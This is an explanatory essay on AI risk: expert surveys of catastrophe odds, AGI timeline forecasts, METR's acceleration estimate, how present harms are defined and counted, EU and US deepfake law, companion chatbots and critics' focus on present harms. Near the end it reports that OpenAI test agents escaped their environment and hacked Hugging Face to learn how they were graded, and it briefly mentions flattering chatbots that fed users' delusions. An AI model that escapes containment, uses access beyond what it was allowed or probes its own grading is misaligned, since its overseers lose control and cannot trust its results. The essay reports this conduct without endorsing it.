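LEAP asked about a handful of risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI that pursues its own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

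For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might do by September 2030. The levels cover ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. "Substantial" harm (level 3) could mean 1 to 99 deaths, or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm (level 4) could mean up to a million deaths. "Catastrophic" harm (level 5) could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable but less tangible, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

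The experts did this twice. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations carry on as they are and add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts. With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, plus inequality and unemployment:

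| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3.44 or lower | over 10% | 11% |

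("Dangerous capabilities" means AI that is able to do mass harm, for instance by deceiving people or designing weapons, whether or not anyone intends it. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems.)

False information has almost as high an average severity as dangerous capabilities. But its chance of causing a catastrophe is much lower, so the experts must have thought it more likely to do middling harm. The average makes the two risks look more alike than they are, because it treats every step on the scale as equal. A risk that is certain to kill 50 people scores 3, and so does one with a 50% chance of killing two million people and a 50% chance of doing no harm, though the second has an expected death toll 20,000 times higher. For minimizing deaths, the chance of catastrophe is therefore a more useful measure than the average.

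If governments take sensible precautions, these experts think the chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities and from weapons would fall by almost half, to 12%. The chance would stay at 11% for inequality and unemployment and at 12% for environmental harm, so a familiar social harm would be about as likely to become catastrophic as AI with dangerous capabilities. One expert explained that inequality is "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems", so modest measures won't reduce it much.

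The evidence for this striking result is fairly weak. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague, so each expert could imagine a different package. The experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so comparing two risks partly means comparing two groups of specialists. About 120 had expertise in dangerous capabilities, 66 in inequality and 34 in environmental harm.

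All the experts were asked to pick the three risks that worried them most over the next five years. Of these experts, 27% picked weapons and cyberattacks, 24% picked power centralization, and 22% picked each of disinformation, the loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities. Even among specialists in AI risk, no concern came close to a majority.

The experts didn't estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and adding the 18 risks together wouldn't give that number because the categories overlap. For example, AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

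### Why the two panels disagree about catastrophe

The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The median LEAP expert put the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even with rapid AI progress. Much of this gap comes from the definitions, since LEAP counts only events that kill over 800 million people, while the Delphi study requires only a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

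The financial threshold is especially easy to reach. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. If the LEAP experts are right about cybercrime, losses reported to the FBI between 2026 and 2030 will total well over $100 billion. AI-enabled fraud could therefore count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study even if it consisted of many ordinary thefts, depending on how much of that total people attribute to AI and whether they add up losses across years.

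Definitions can't explain the whole gap, however. LEAP's smaller harm event has the same financial threshold as a Delphi catastrophe and requires only 50 deaths, so it should be more likely. Yet the LEAP experts' answers imply a chance of about 15% by 2031, below the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Some of the remaining difference may arise because LEAP's question excludes losses that build up gradually and harms such as the collapse of democracy.

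The rest of the difference probably comes from who answered. The Delphi experts specialize in AI risk, some of them nominated themselves, and 79% of those who gave a region live in Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But specialists may also know about dangers that generalists haven't considered, so this pattern isn't a good enough reason to trust the lower number. The pattern also doesn't always hold, since superforecasters gave LEAP's harm event a higher probability than the experts did.

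Wording also mattered in an older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Its results are now mainly of historical interest. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI better and cheaper than humans at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely good one. More researchers worried about present harms than about exotic ones. About 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 73% for AI that helps dangerous groups make things like engineered viruses.

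The same researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a date of 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. Since a change of wording can move the date by 69 years, neither estimate is very precise.

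Probabilities like these measure how strongly people believe something. An engineer can estimate how often a type of dam fails from records of similar dams, but there are no such records for advanced AI. These estimates still show which risks informed people take seriously and whether they think a risk is closer to one in ten or one in a thousand, though they can't establish that a risk is 10% rather than 5%.

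### When AGI might arrive

LEAP's forecasts for harm and benefit both depend on how fast AI progresses, which experts disagree about more than almost anything else. In its spring 2026 round, the institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. The experts' date for when AGI becomes more likely than not is several years later than 2050, because the 2050 figure excludes the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

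Other forecasters gave much earlier dates in the autumn. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). He made the forecast in an interview with The Wall Street Journal Magazine, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026).

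The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has returned to forecasts close to its original dates. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

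| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes this century |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | Within two to three years |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
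| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The gap reflects a disagreement about how fast AI will improve rather than a difference in definitions. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could beat top experts at virtually everything more than twenty years before LEAP's median date for beating 90% of professionals, even though the first milestone is mostly harder.

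The main new evidence comes from METR, which tests AI systems and estimates how fast they improve. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staff numbers. They estimated that scores on a broad index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

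The cause of the acceleration matters because AI that speeds up AI research can produce better AI, which then speeds up research further. A company that doubled its pace by doubling its staff would need to keep hiring to keep accelerating, but this loop could continue with much less human effort. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

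The news changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts abruptly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates were only slightly earlier than before. If about 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, AI alone makes progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. After the news, they projected the trend in several ways. A straight-line projection of recent progress gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, reports of how much AI speeds up research staff gave mid-2028, and their own model, limited to the runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Several of these methods draw on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

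METR's estimate should be treated with caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny adds that METR offered two explanations for the difference, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Different choices in the analysis gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The estimate also covers well-specified tasks, and much of the work in LEAP's definition of AGI, such as managing a hospital ward or running a lawsuit, isn't well specified.

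Past forecasts give some guide to whom to believe. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. LEAP's results fit this pattern. In the spring round, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the round closed, METR had already measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

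People who predicted very fast progress have also been wrong, but by less. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to eighteen months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same proportion would still put AGI within ten years, between 2028 and 2035, though a rule that worked for short forecasts may not work for longer ones.

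LEAP's 2050 date therefore deserves less weight than the size of the panel might suggest. The institute also collected the forecasts six months before METR published its assessment. The very early dates rest heavily on a single year of progress at one company, and governments may intervene. The LEAP experts gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

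Someone who accepts the early dates for AGI should rely mainly on the "rapid" column of LEAP's forecasts, where both the dangers and the benefits are much larger, while someone who expects AGI in 2050 should rely more on the "slow" column. These two people could agree with every number in the table and still expect the coming decades to go very differently.

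## What counts as a present harm and what halting it would mean

AI systems are already causing harm, but people count that harm so differently that a regulator could truthfully report both success and failure from the same year's figures. Present harms should still be easier to agree about than when AGI will arrive, on which experts differ by decades.

### Harms, wrongs and risks

An event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose police arrest a man because facial recognition software wrongly matched his face to a suspect's. The harm is how much worse his days in custody were than the days he would have spent at work and at home. If officers were about to arrest him anyway because a witness had mistakenly named him, the software's error left him no worse off.

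A wrong is a violation of someone's rights, and it may leave no measurable loss. Suppose a man makes a fake sexual image of a colleague, looks at it and deletes it. She never finds out, and her life is unaffected. Most people would still say he wronged her. Conversely, a shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop across the road is worse off, but nobody has violated her rights.

A risk is only a chance of harm. A self-driving car that runs a red light at an empty crossing has hurt nobody, though it might hurt someone next time.

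Present harms include both damage and wrongs, but not risks. This definition affects the totals. A count of losses would leave out the deleted image, while anyone counting wrongs would have to decide whether an image seen by 10,000 people is one wrong or many.

### A framework for sorting real cases

Researchers who collect real cases need stricter rules for what counts as harm. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) proposed such rules in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that had spent a year labelling about 100 incidents. Other researchers have built on their framework, including Saeri and colleagues, who adapted it for the severity scale in their Delphi study.

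In this framework, an AI harm has four elements. An *entity* (a person, group, company, place or thing) experiences a *harm event* or *harm issue* that can be *directly linked* to the behaviour of an *AI system*. Harm definitely occurred in a harm event, whereas a harm issue is a case where it didn't but reasonably could have.

Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that can't see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, which they treat as an especially pressing harm issue. If the crossing is empty, the fault is still a harm issue, because it could injure someone later. Their term "AI harm" therefore includes risks, and someone counting present harms would count only the harm events.

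For a harm to be directly linked to AI, it must be one that would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently, though AI doesn't have to be the only cause. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase don't count this as an AI harm, since the AI played no part in the crash. They do count the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the software in a self-driving Uber struggled to recognize people who crossed the road away from a crossing. The system doesn't have to malfunction, so deepfake pornography counts even though the AI does exactly what its user wants.

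The framework also separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a lost income, from intangible harm, such as distress or discrimination. The same system can cause both. Fraud-detection software led the Dutch tax authority to wrongly accuse thousands of families, which pushed many into debt. Immigrant families were accused disproportionately because the software counted a second nationality as a sign of risk.

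CSET's annotators agreed much more often about tangible harms than about intangible ones. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera failed to broadcast a match because it kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Whether the fans or the referee suffered harm is a matter of opinion. The framework also counts violations of rights as intangible harm, alongside pain and suffering, so it doesn't separate wrongs from harms that are merely hard to observe.

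### What incident databases record and miss

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm. The database held just over 540 incidents in June 2023. By the end of July 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1,618, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

Atherton warns readers not to treat the incident counts as measures of how often harm occurs. Atherton added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 101 for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 108 for the next three months (Atherton, 2026). At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which is far more than the country's share of the world's AI harm. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press. Some of the other new entries are years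 old, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from news articles. In November 2026 its total was about 18,935, nearly twelve times the other database's. The total includes hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm. The OECD notes that media coverage of incidents is growing but has fallen as a share of all news about AI.

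Both collections depend on what journalists find interesting. More than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English when Hoffmann and Frase examined it. A deepfake of a prime minister makes the news, but if biased software denies loans to 10,000 people, they may never learn why. Companies could report much more, but *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) points out that, without a legal duty, they have little incentive to reveal problems that could lead to lawsuits or bad publicity. This probably helps explain why only 2% of the incidents in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries, happened before the AI system was released.

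The tracker uses a language model to rate how much harm each incident did in thirteen categories. MIT says the tracker misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to AI, because it rates incidents one at a time. Only 5 of the 148 incidents in Atherton's latest batch concern jobs, prices or other economic harms, while 27 concern scams and impersonation. Even those 27 are a tiny sample of such crimes, which forecasters expect to grow quickly.

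Nobody has a good estimate of the total number of victims. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, say that documented harms affect "anywhere from thousands to hundreds of thousands of people". The databases help show what kinds of harm exist and how they come about, but they can't show whether a harm has stopped.

### Three meanings of "halting"

Someone who promises to halt a harm could mean that it will *end* entirely. They could mean that it will fall below a *tolerated rate*, which is how governments treat road deaths and traces of pesticide in food. Or they could mean that every victim will have a *remedy* and that someone will answer for it, even if the harm continues.

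Suppose people use an AI product a million times in its first year and three million times in its second. The number of incidents rises from 100 to 150, with one victim in each. The product's owner also starts paying compensation and removing harmful material quickly, so many more victims get a remedy (all these numbers are invented):

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
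| Victims | 100 | 150 |
| Victims per million uses | 100 | 50 |
| Victims who get a remedy | 20 | 120 |
| Victims who get none | 80 | 30 |

Anyone who wanted the harm to end will call the second year a failure, since there are more victims than before. A regulator that tolerates 60 victims per million uses can say it met its target. Remedies are much better in the second year, but 30 people still have received none.

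Whether the falling rate is good news depends on what the extra uses replace. Suppose the product is a self-driving taxi, and in the first year people made the other two million trips in ordinary cars, which injured 80 people per million trips. The three million trips then injured 260 people in the first year (100 in AI taxis and 160 in ordinary cars) and 150 in the second. This is a success because 110 fewer people were hurt overall, even though AI taxis injured more people than in the first year.

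Now suppose the product is an image generator and the victims are people in fake sexual images. The extra two million pictures, mostly of cats and birthday cakes, don't replace anything dangerous, and the 50 additional victims gain nothing from them. The lower rate may mean that the developer's safeguards have improved, which is relevant to how much blame it deserves, but the developer could also halve the rate just by attracting more people who want harmless pictures. The number of victims is the better measure of harm, and it has gone up by half.

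Both versions assume someone has counted all the victims. If the figures came from a database that caught 20% of incidents in the first year and 40% in the second, the recorded rise from 100 to 150 would mean the true number had fallen from 500 to 375.

### Sexual deepfakes

The European Union has tried to end part of this harm by banning AI systems that produce it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to prohibit systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

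A developer breaks the law by selling or releasing a system whose purpose is to make such material, or one built for other purposes that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent such results or make them sufficiently unlikely. The EU therefore aims to eliminate purpose-built "nudifier" apps but accepts a low rate of abuse from general image generators. Users break the law only if they are trying to make the prohibited material.

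The EU's ban on intimate images rests partly on rights such as dignity and privacy, and it applies whether or not a victim can show a loss. But it doesn't cover every image that people would consider wrong, because it excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. Masnick recounts on the website Techdirt that around the start of 2026, users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok were making pictures of real people, including children, in bikinis. Many such pictures of adults would probably be legal under the ban.

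Enforcement may be difficult too. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. An app with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk at most €70,000, and regulators would first have to find its owner. The European Commission's consultation on guidelines for interpreting the ban also runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

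The United States relies more on remedies. Under the federal Take It Down Act, online platforms must remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can complain when a platform misses the deadline. People who publish such images can also be prosecuted. Atherton's list includes two cases under the Act. In one, a New Jersey man allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography.

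Minnesota has gone further and banned nudification technology itself. Musk's company xAI has sued to block the law. Masnick condemns both the apps and Musk, but he thinks the suit is right because the law is so broad that it violates freedom of speech.

The best figures from before the EU ban come from Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*. Between 26 and 30 September 2026 they searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or indecent photographs of women in public life. They found results for 50 MEPs, 46 of them women, or about one in six women in the parliament. Some MEPs appear in more than one row of the table:

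| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Fake sexual images currently online | 8 |
| A page about the MEP with a link to an AI nudifier | 22 |
| Another active page, such as a request for images | 11 |
| A search result whose content nobody can now find | 37 |
| A search result from a website that authorities have removed | 26 |

The one-in-six figure is easy to misread. Only eight MEPs, all women, had fake sexual images online at the time, and for some of the others the images may never have existed. But the search missed any images in private messages or on other websites. It also covered only politicians, whereas Atherton's list includes fake nude images of students at schools in Texas, Tasmania and Illinois.

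These findings also show the limits of a remedy that starts with a complaint. A victim has to find the images before she can report them, and Shultz and colleagues point out that they have often spread by then. Authorities seized one deepfake website, CFAKE, in June 2026, yet in late September Google still returned results from it for ten MEPs. The researchers want regulators to judge success by how much abuse they prevent rather than how many images they remove. That seems right for deepfakes, since removing an image can't make the people who saw it forget it. Victims still need a fast way to get existing images removed, and Shultz and colleagues criticize the EU for setting no fixed deadline like the American one.

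In early December 2026, nobody could know whether the ban was working. Someone who repeats the search in a year should look first at the 22 MEPs whose pages linked to nudifiers, because those apps are what the ban targets. The total of 50 would be a poor test because old images and search results can stay online for years, even if nobody makes another image. A fall wouldn't prove much by itself either, since Google might have cleaned up its results or the makers might have moved to private groups. Comparing the EU with countries that have no ban would better show what would have happened without it.

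### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots are programs that people talk to as friends, romantic partners or fictional characters. Character.AI, one of the best-known services, faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In October 2025 it announced it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

A year later, on 12 October, the company announced its bankruptcy, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced that the service would keep running and that the buyer would receive users' data,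 except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

Excluding minors could end the harm to them on this one service, if children can't get around the rule by lying about their age. Those who leave may turn to general chatbots, which carry some of the same dangers. Several of the eleven chatbot incidents in Atherton's latest batch involve ChatGPT, including allegations about suicides and violent attacks, though not all of the people involved were minors.

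The incident databases can't show whether the rate of harm has fallen. Researchers would need to know how many minors use companion chatbots, how long they spend on them and how many come to harm, both before and after each change. One entry concerns an 11-year-old whom Character.AI's chatbots reportedly exposed to sexual, violent and self-harm content. The database dates the incident to June 2024, but Atherton added it about two years later, so a year with few entries may only mean that nobody has added the cases yet.

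It is also hard to establish what would have happened without the chatbot. A teenager who dies by suicide may have been depressed or bullied long before downloading it. The conversations might show that the chatbot encouraged the suicide, which is strong evidence that it contributed, but they can't show whether the teenager would have lived without it. The exposure of the 11-year-old is simpler because a company that lets its product send sexual content to a child has wronged the child, whether or not a psychologist later finds lasting damage.

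The company was once valued at more than $1 billion and sold for a small fraction of that in bankruptcy. That looks like accountability, but a bankrupt company is a poor source of compensation. Courts usually pause lawsuits against it, and people with claims have to share what is left with its other creditors. A regulator that wanted victims to have a remedy would need to make companies carry insurance or set money aside in advance.

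### Cases that test the definition

Gradual job losses are difficult to classify because the victims often can't be named. Suppose a call centre with 1,000 workers loses 100 of them a year to retirement and other jobs, and AI allows the company to stop replacing them. The company hasn't fired anyone, but the people it would have hired are worse off, and they will never know who they are. If they form an identifiable group, such as school-leavers in a town with few other employers, the loss is still a present harm. It usually isn't a wrong, since nobody has a right to a job that a company no longer needs done. Ending such losses would mean forbidding companies to become more efficient, so remedies such as unemployment insurance and retraining are a more sensible aim.

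Holding back a useful AI tool can also leave people worse off. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Rama Elluru of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organization, called failing to gain the benefits of AI "a big harm in itself" in Axios' *A new way to classify powerful AI* (2023).

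If a hospital refused to use the tool, some women would find out about their cancer later than they could have. But under the CSET framework, an AI harm must be linked to an AI system's behaviour, and an unused system has no behaviour. It is clearer to call the delay a lost benefit and count it as a disadvantage of caution. Otherwise, "stop present harms" would include "adopt every helpful AI tool" and would no longer be a distinct aim.

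The size of the lost benefit is also uncertain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have made anyone ill. Regulators can avoid losing some benefits by drafting bans narrowly. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes, for example, allows medical images such as mammograms, normally with the patient's consent.

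A feared future risk can also suddenly become a present harm, as happened in July 2026, when AI agents being tested broke into another company's systems.

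## The argument that success now means halting present harms

Many critics of the AI industry think the next ten years will have gone well if the harms AI already causes have stopped. They seldom set out their reasoning in full, but their writings supply five premises:

1. Present harms are known, and people can trace them to someone responsible.
2. Remedies exist and can work within a decade.
3. Claims about the far future are too uncertain to steer by.
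4. People agree more readily on what is bad than on what is ideal.
5. People whom AI harms now have rights that hypothetical future gains can't outweigh.

The conclusion is that the realistic measure of success for the decade is whether present harms stop. This could be the modest claim that stopping them is a good measure, even for a government with other goals, or the strong claim that stopping them is the only goal that should count.

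*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) comes closest to stating the full argument. It is a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates how companies and governments use algorithms. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp want policymakers to concentrate on harms that people can document and on the companies behind them. They don't make the strong claim, because they say they take long-term risks seriously and object only to AGI as the sole focus. Critics often add that talk of extinction uses up scarce public attention, but none of the five premises depends on that.

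### Culprits and remedies

In their 2023 response to the pause letter, Gebru and colleagues wrote that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". A court can fine the company that built a model but not the model itself. Gebru and colleagues wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, identify synthetic media, and take responsibility for what their products generate.

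*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) applies the same idea to the July 2026 breach. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and onto the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Many news reports described a model that had "gone rogue", language that Ball thinks misdirects responsibility. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

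Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI, by its own account, saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue. A regulator can ask which people made that decision.

Some present harms are even easier to trace. Before elections in Germany and Switzerland, AlgorithmWatch tested the safeguards meant to stop chatbots from spreading misinformation and found that they didn't reliably recognize regional candidates. This was a specific fault, and the company responsible was known and could fix it.

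The best evidence that remedies work comes from older industries. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, collects this evidence. It argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it with fairly ordinary policies. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines all once competed by skimping on safety, because workers and customers bore the consequences. This competition ended when regulators made the companies bear those consequences themselves.

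Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Cruise deployed its cars aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Remedies can also come quickly. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that limit such trading.

But the same essay explains why many present harms differ from a car crash. After a crash, investigators can usually establish whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still can't agree on how much social media algorithms have contributed to polarization, and regulators have been slow to act. Even for cars, today's safety standards took more than a century to develop, and in the first decades of motoring people didn't think safety was the manufacturer's job. A decade may be enough to fix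 a chatbot's list of candidates, but repairing public trust may take far longer.

The critics' own lists mix harms that have a definite culprit with harms for which responsibility is hard to assign. Ball names fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, breach of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy. Fraud has a culprit even if the police can't find him, but it is much harder to say who is responsible when a voter changes her mind after seeing twenty fake videos and two hundred real advertisements.

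In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) uses a table to argue that observable risks deserve priority over speculative ones. But of his three observable risks, he rates only job loss as highly tractable. He rates bias as medium and the concentration of power as low, so a risk can be observable and still be hard to reduce. His figure for jobs, more than 300 million "at risk", is also a forecast rather than a count of people who have lost work.

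Defenders can reply that tracing harms is difficult partly because companies keep the evidence to themselves. If lenders had to record every automated refusal, a court could spot discrimination in the records even if no applicant had suspected it. This reply works well for bias, which shows up in statistics, but much less well for polarization or concentrated power, where the facts are often public and people disagree about what caused them.

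The first two premises therefore hold for fraud, fake sexual images, unsafe vehicles and biased decisions, but are much weaker for harms that build up across a whole society. This should worry supporters of the premises such as Gebru and colleagues, who care a great deal about the concentration of power, because a measure of success that counted only traceable harms would leave it out.

The list of present harms also keeps changing. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) notes that the popularity of AI companions and the delusions some users develop with flattering chatbots surprised most observers. AI manipulation of elections, which many people had thought imminent, had not happened by then. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's social effects three to five years ahead are "anyone's guess", even if AI stops improving. They therefore recommend resilience,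 meaning the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage, over "trying to prevent all harm". Someone who shares their view of technology would build hospitals, courts and newspapers that can cope with harms nobody has identified yet, which is a different aim from stopping the harms known in 2026.

### Uncertain forecasts

Critics distrust claims about the future. Ball complains that Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction seems "plucked out of thin air". Loi and colleagues also object that such numbers are only personal judgements. They object even more to the way some longtermists multiply a small probability by an almost endless number of future people, so that the result outweighs any present concern.

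They also accuse the industry of technological determinism, or treating AGI as something that will arrive whatever anyone does. Policymakers then ask how to adapt to AGI instead of whether they want it. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't support a focus on present harms. If governments can still decide whether companies build AGI, that may be the most important decision they make this decade, and they can't make it well without thinking about what AGI would do.

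Narayanan and Kapoor make this case most carefully in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They note that forecasters have neither past cases of AI catastrophe nor a precise model of it to work from, and that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already fixed, so the true chance was either 0% or 100%, and further measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because nobody can measure decisions that leaders haven't made yet. They compare catastrophe from misaligned AI to the asteroid, and call it a speculative risk because research might show that the true risk is zero.

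However, the asteroid is a poor example for anyone who wants to set such risks aside, because astronomers responded to the 2% estimate by pointing more telescopes at it. A regulator who assigns no staff to preparedness because the probabilities are unreliable is acting as if the probability were close to zero, an estimate with no better basis than Hubinger's.

A decision can also be easy when the probability is very uncertain. Suppose one extra member of staff could reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by a hundredth of whatever that chance is:

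| Chance of the disaster | Expected lives saved by one post |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.0001% | 0.01 |

The first two rows differ a hundredfold, but most governments would fund the post in either case. The uncertainty matters only to someone who thinks the third row is a serious possibility.

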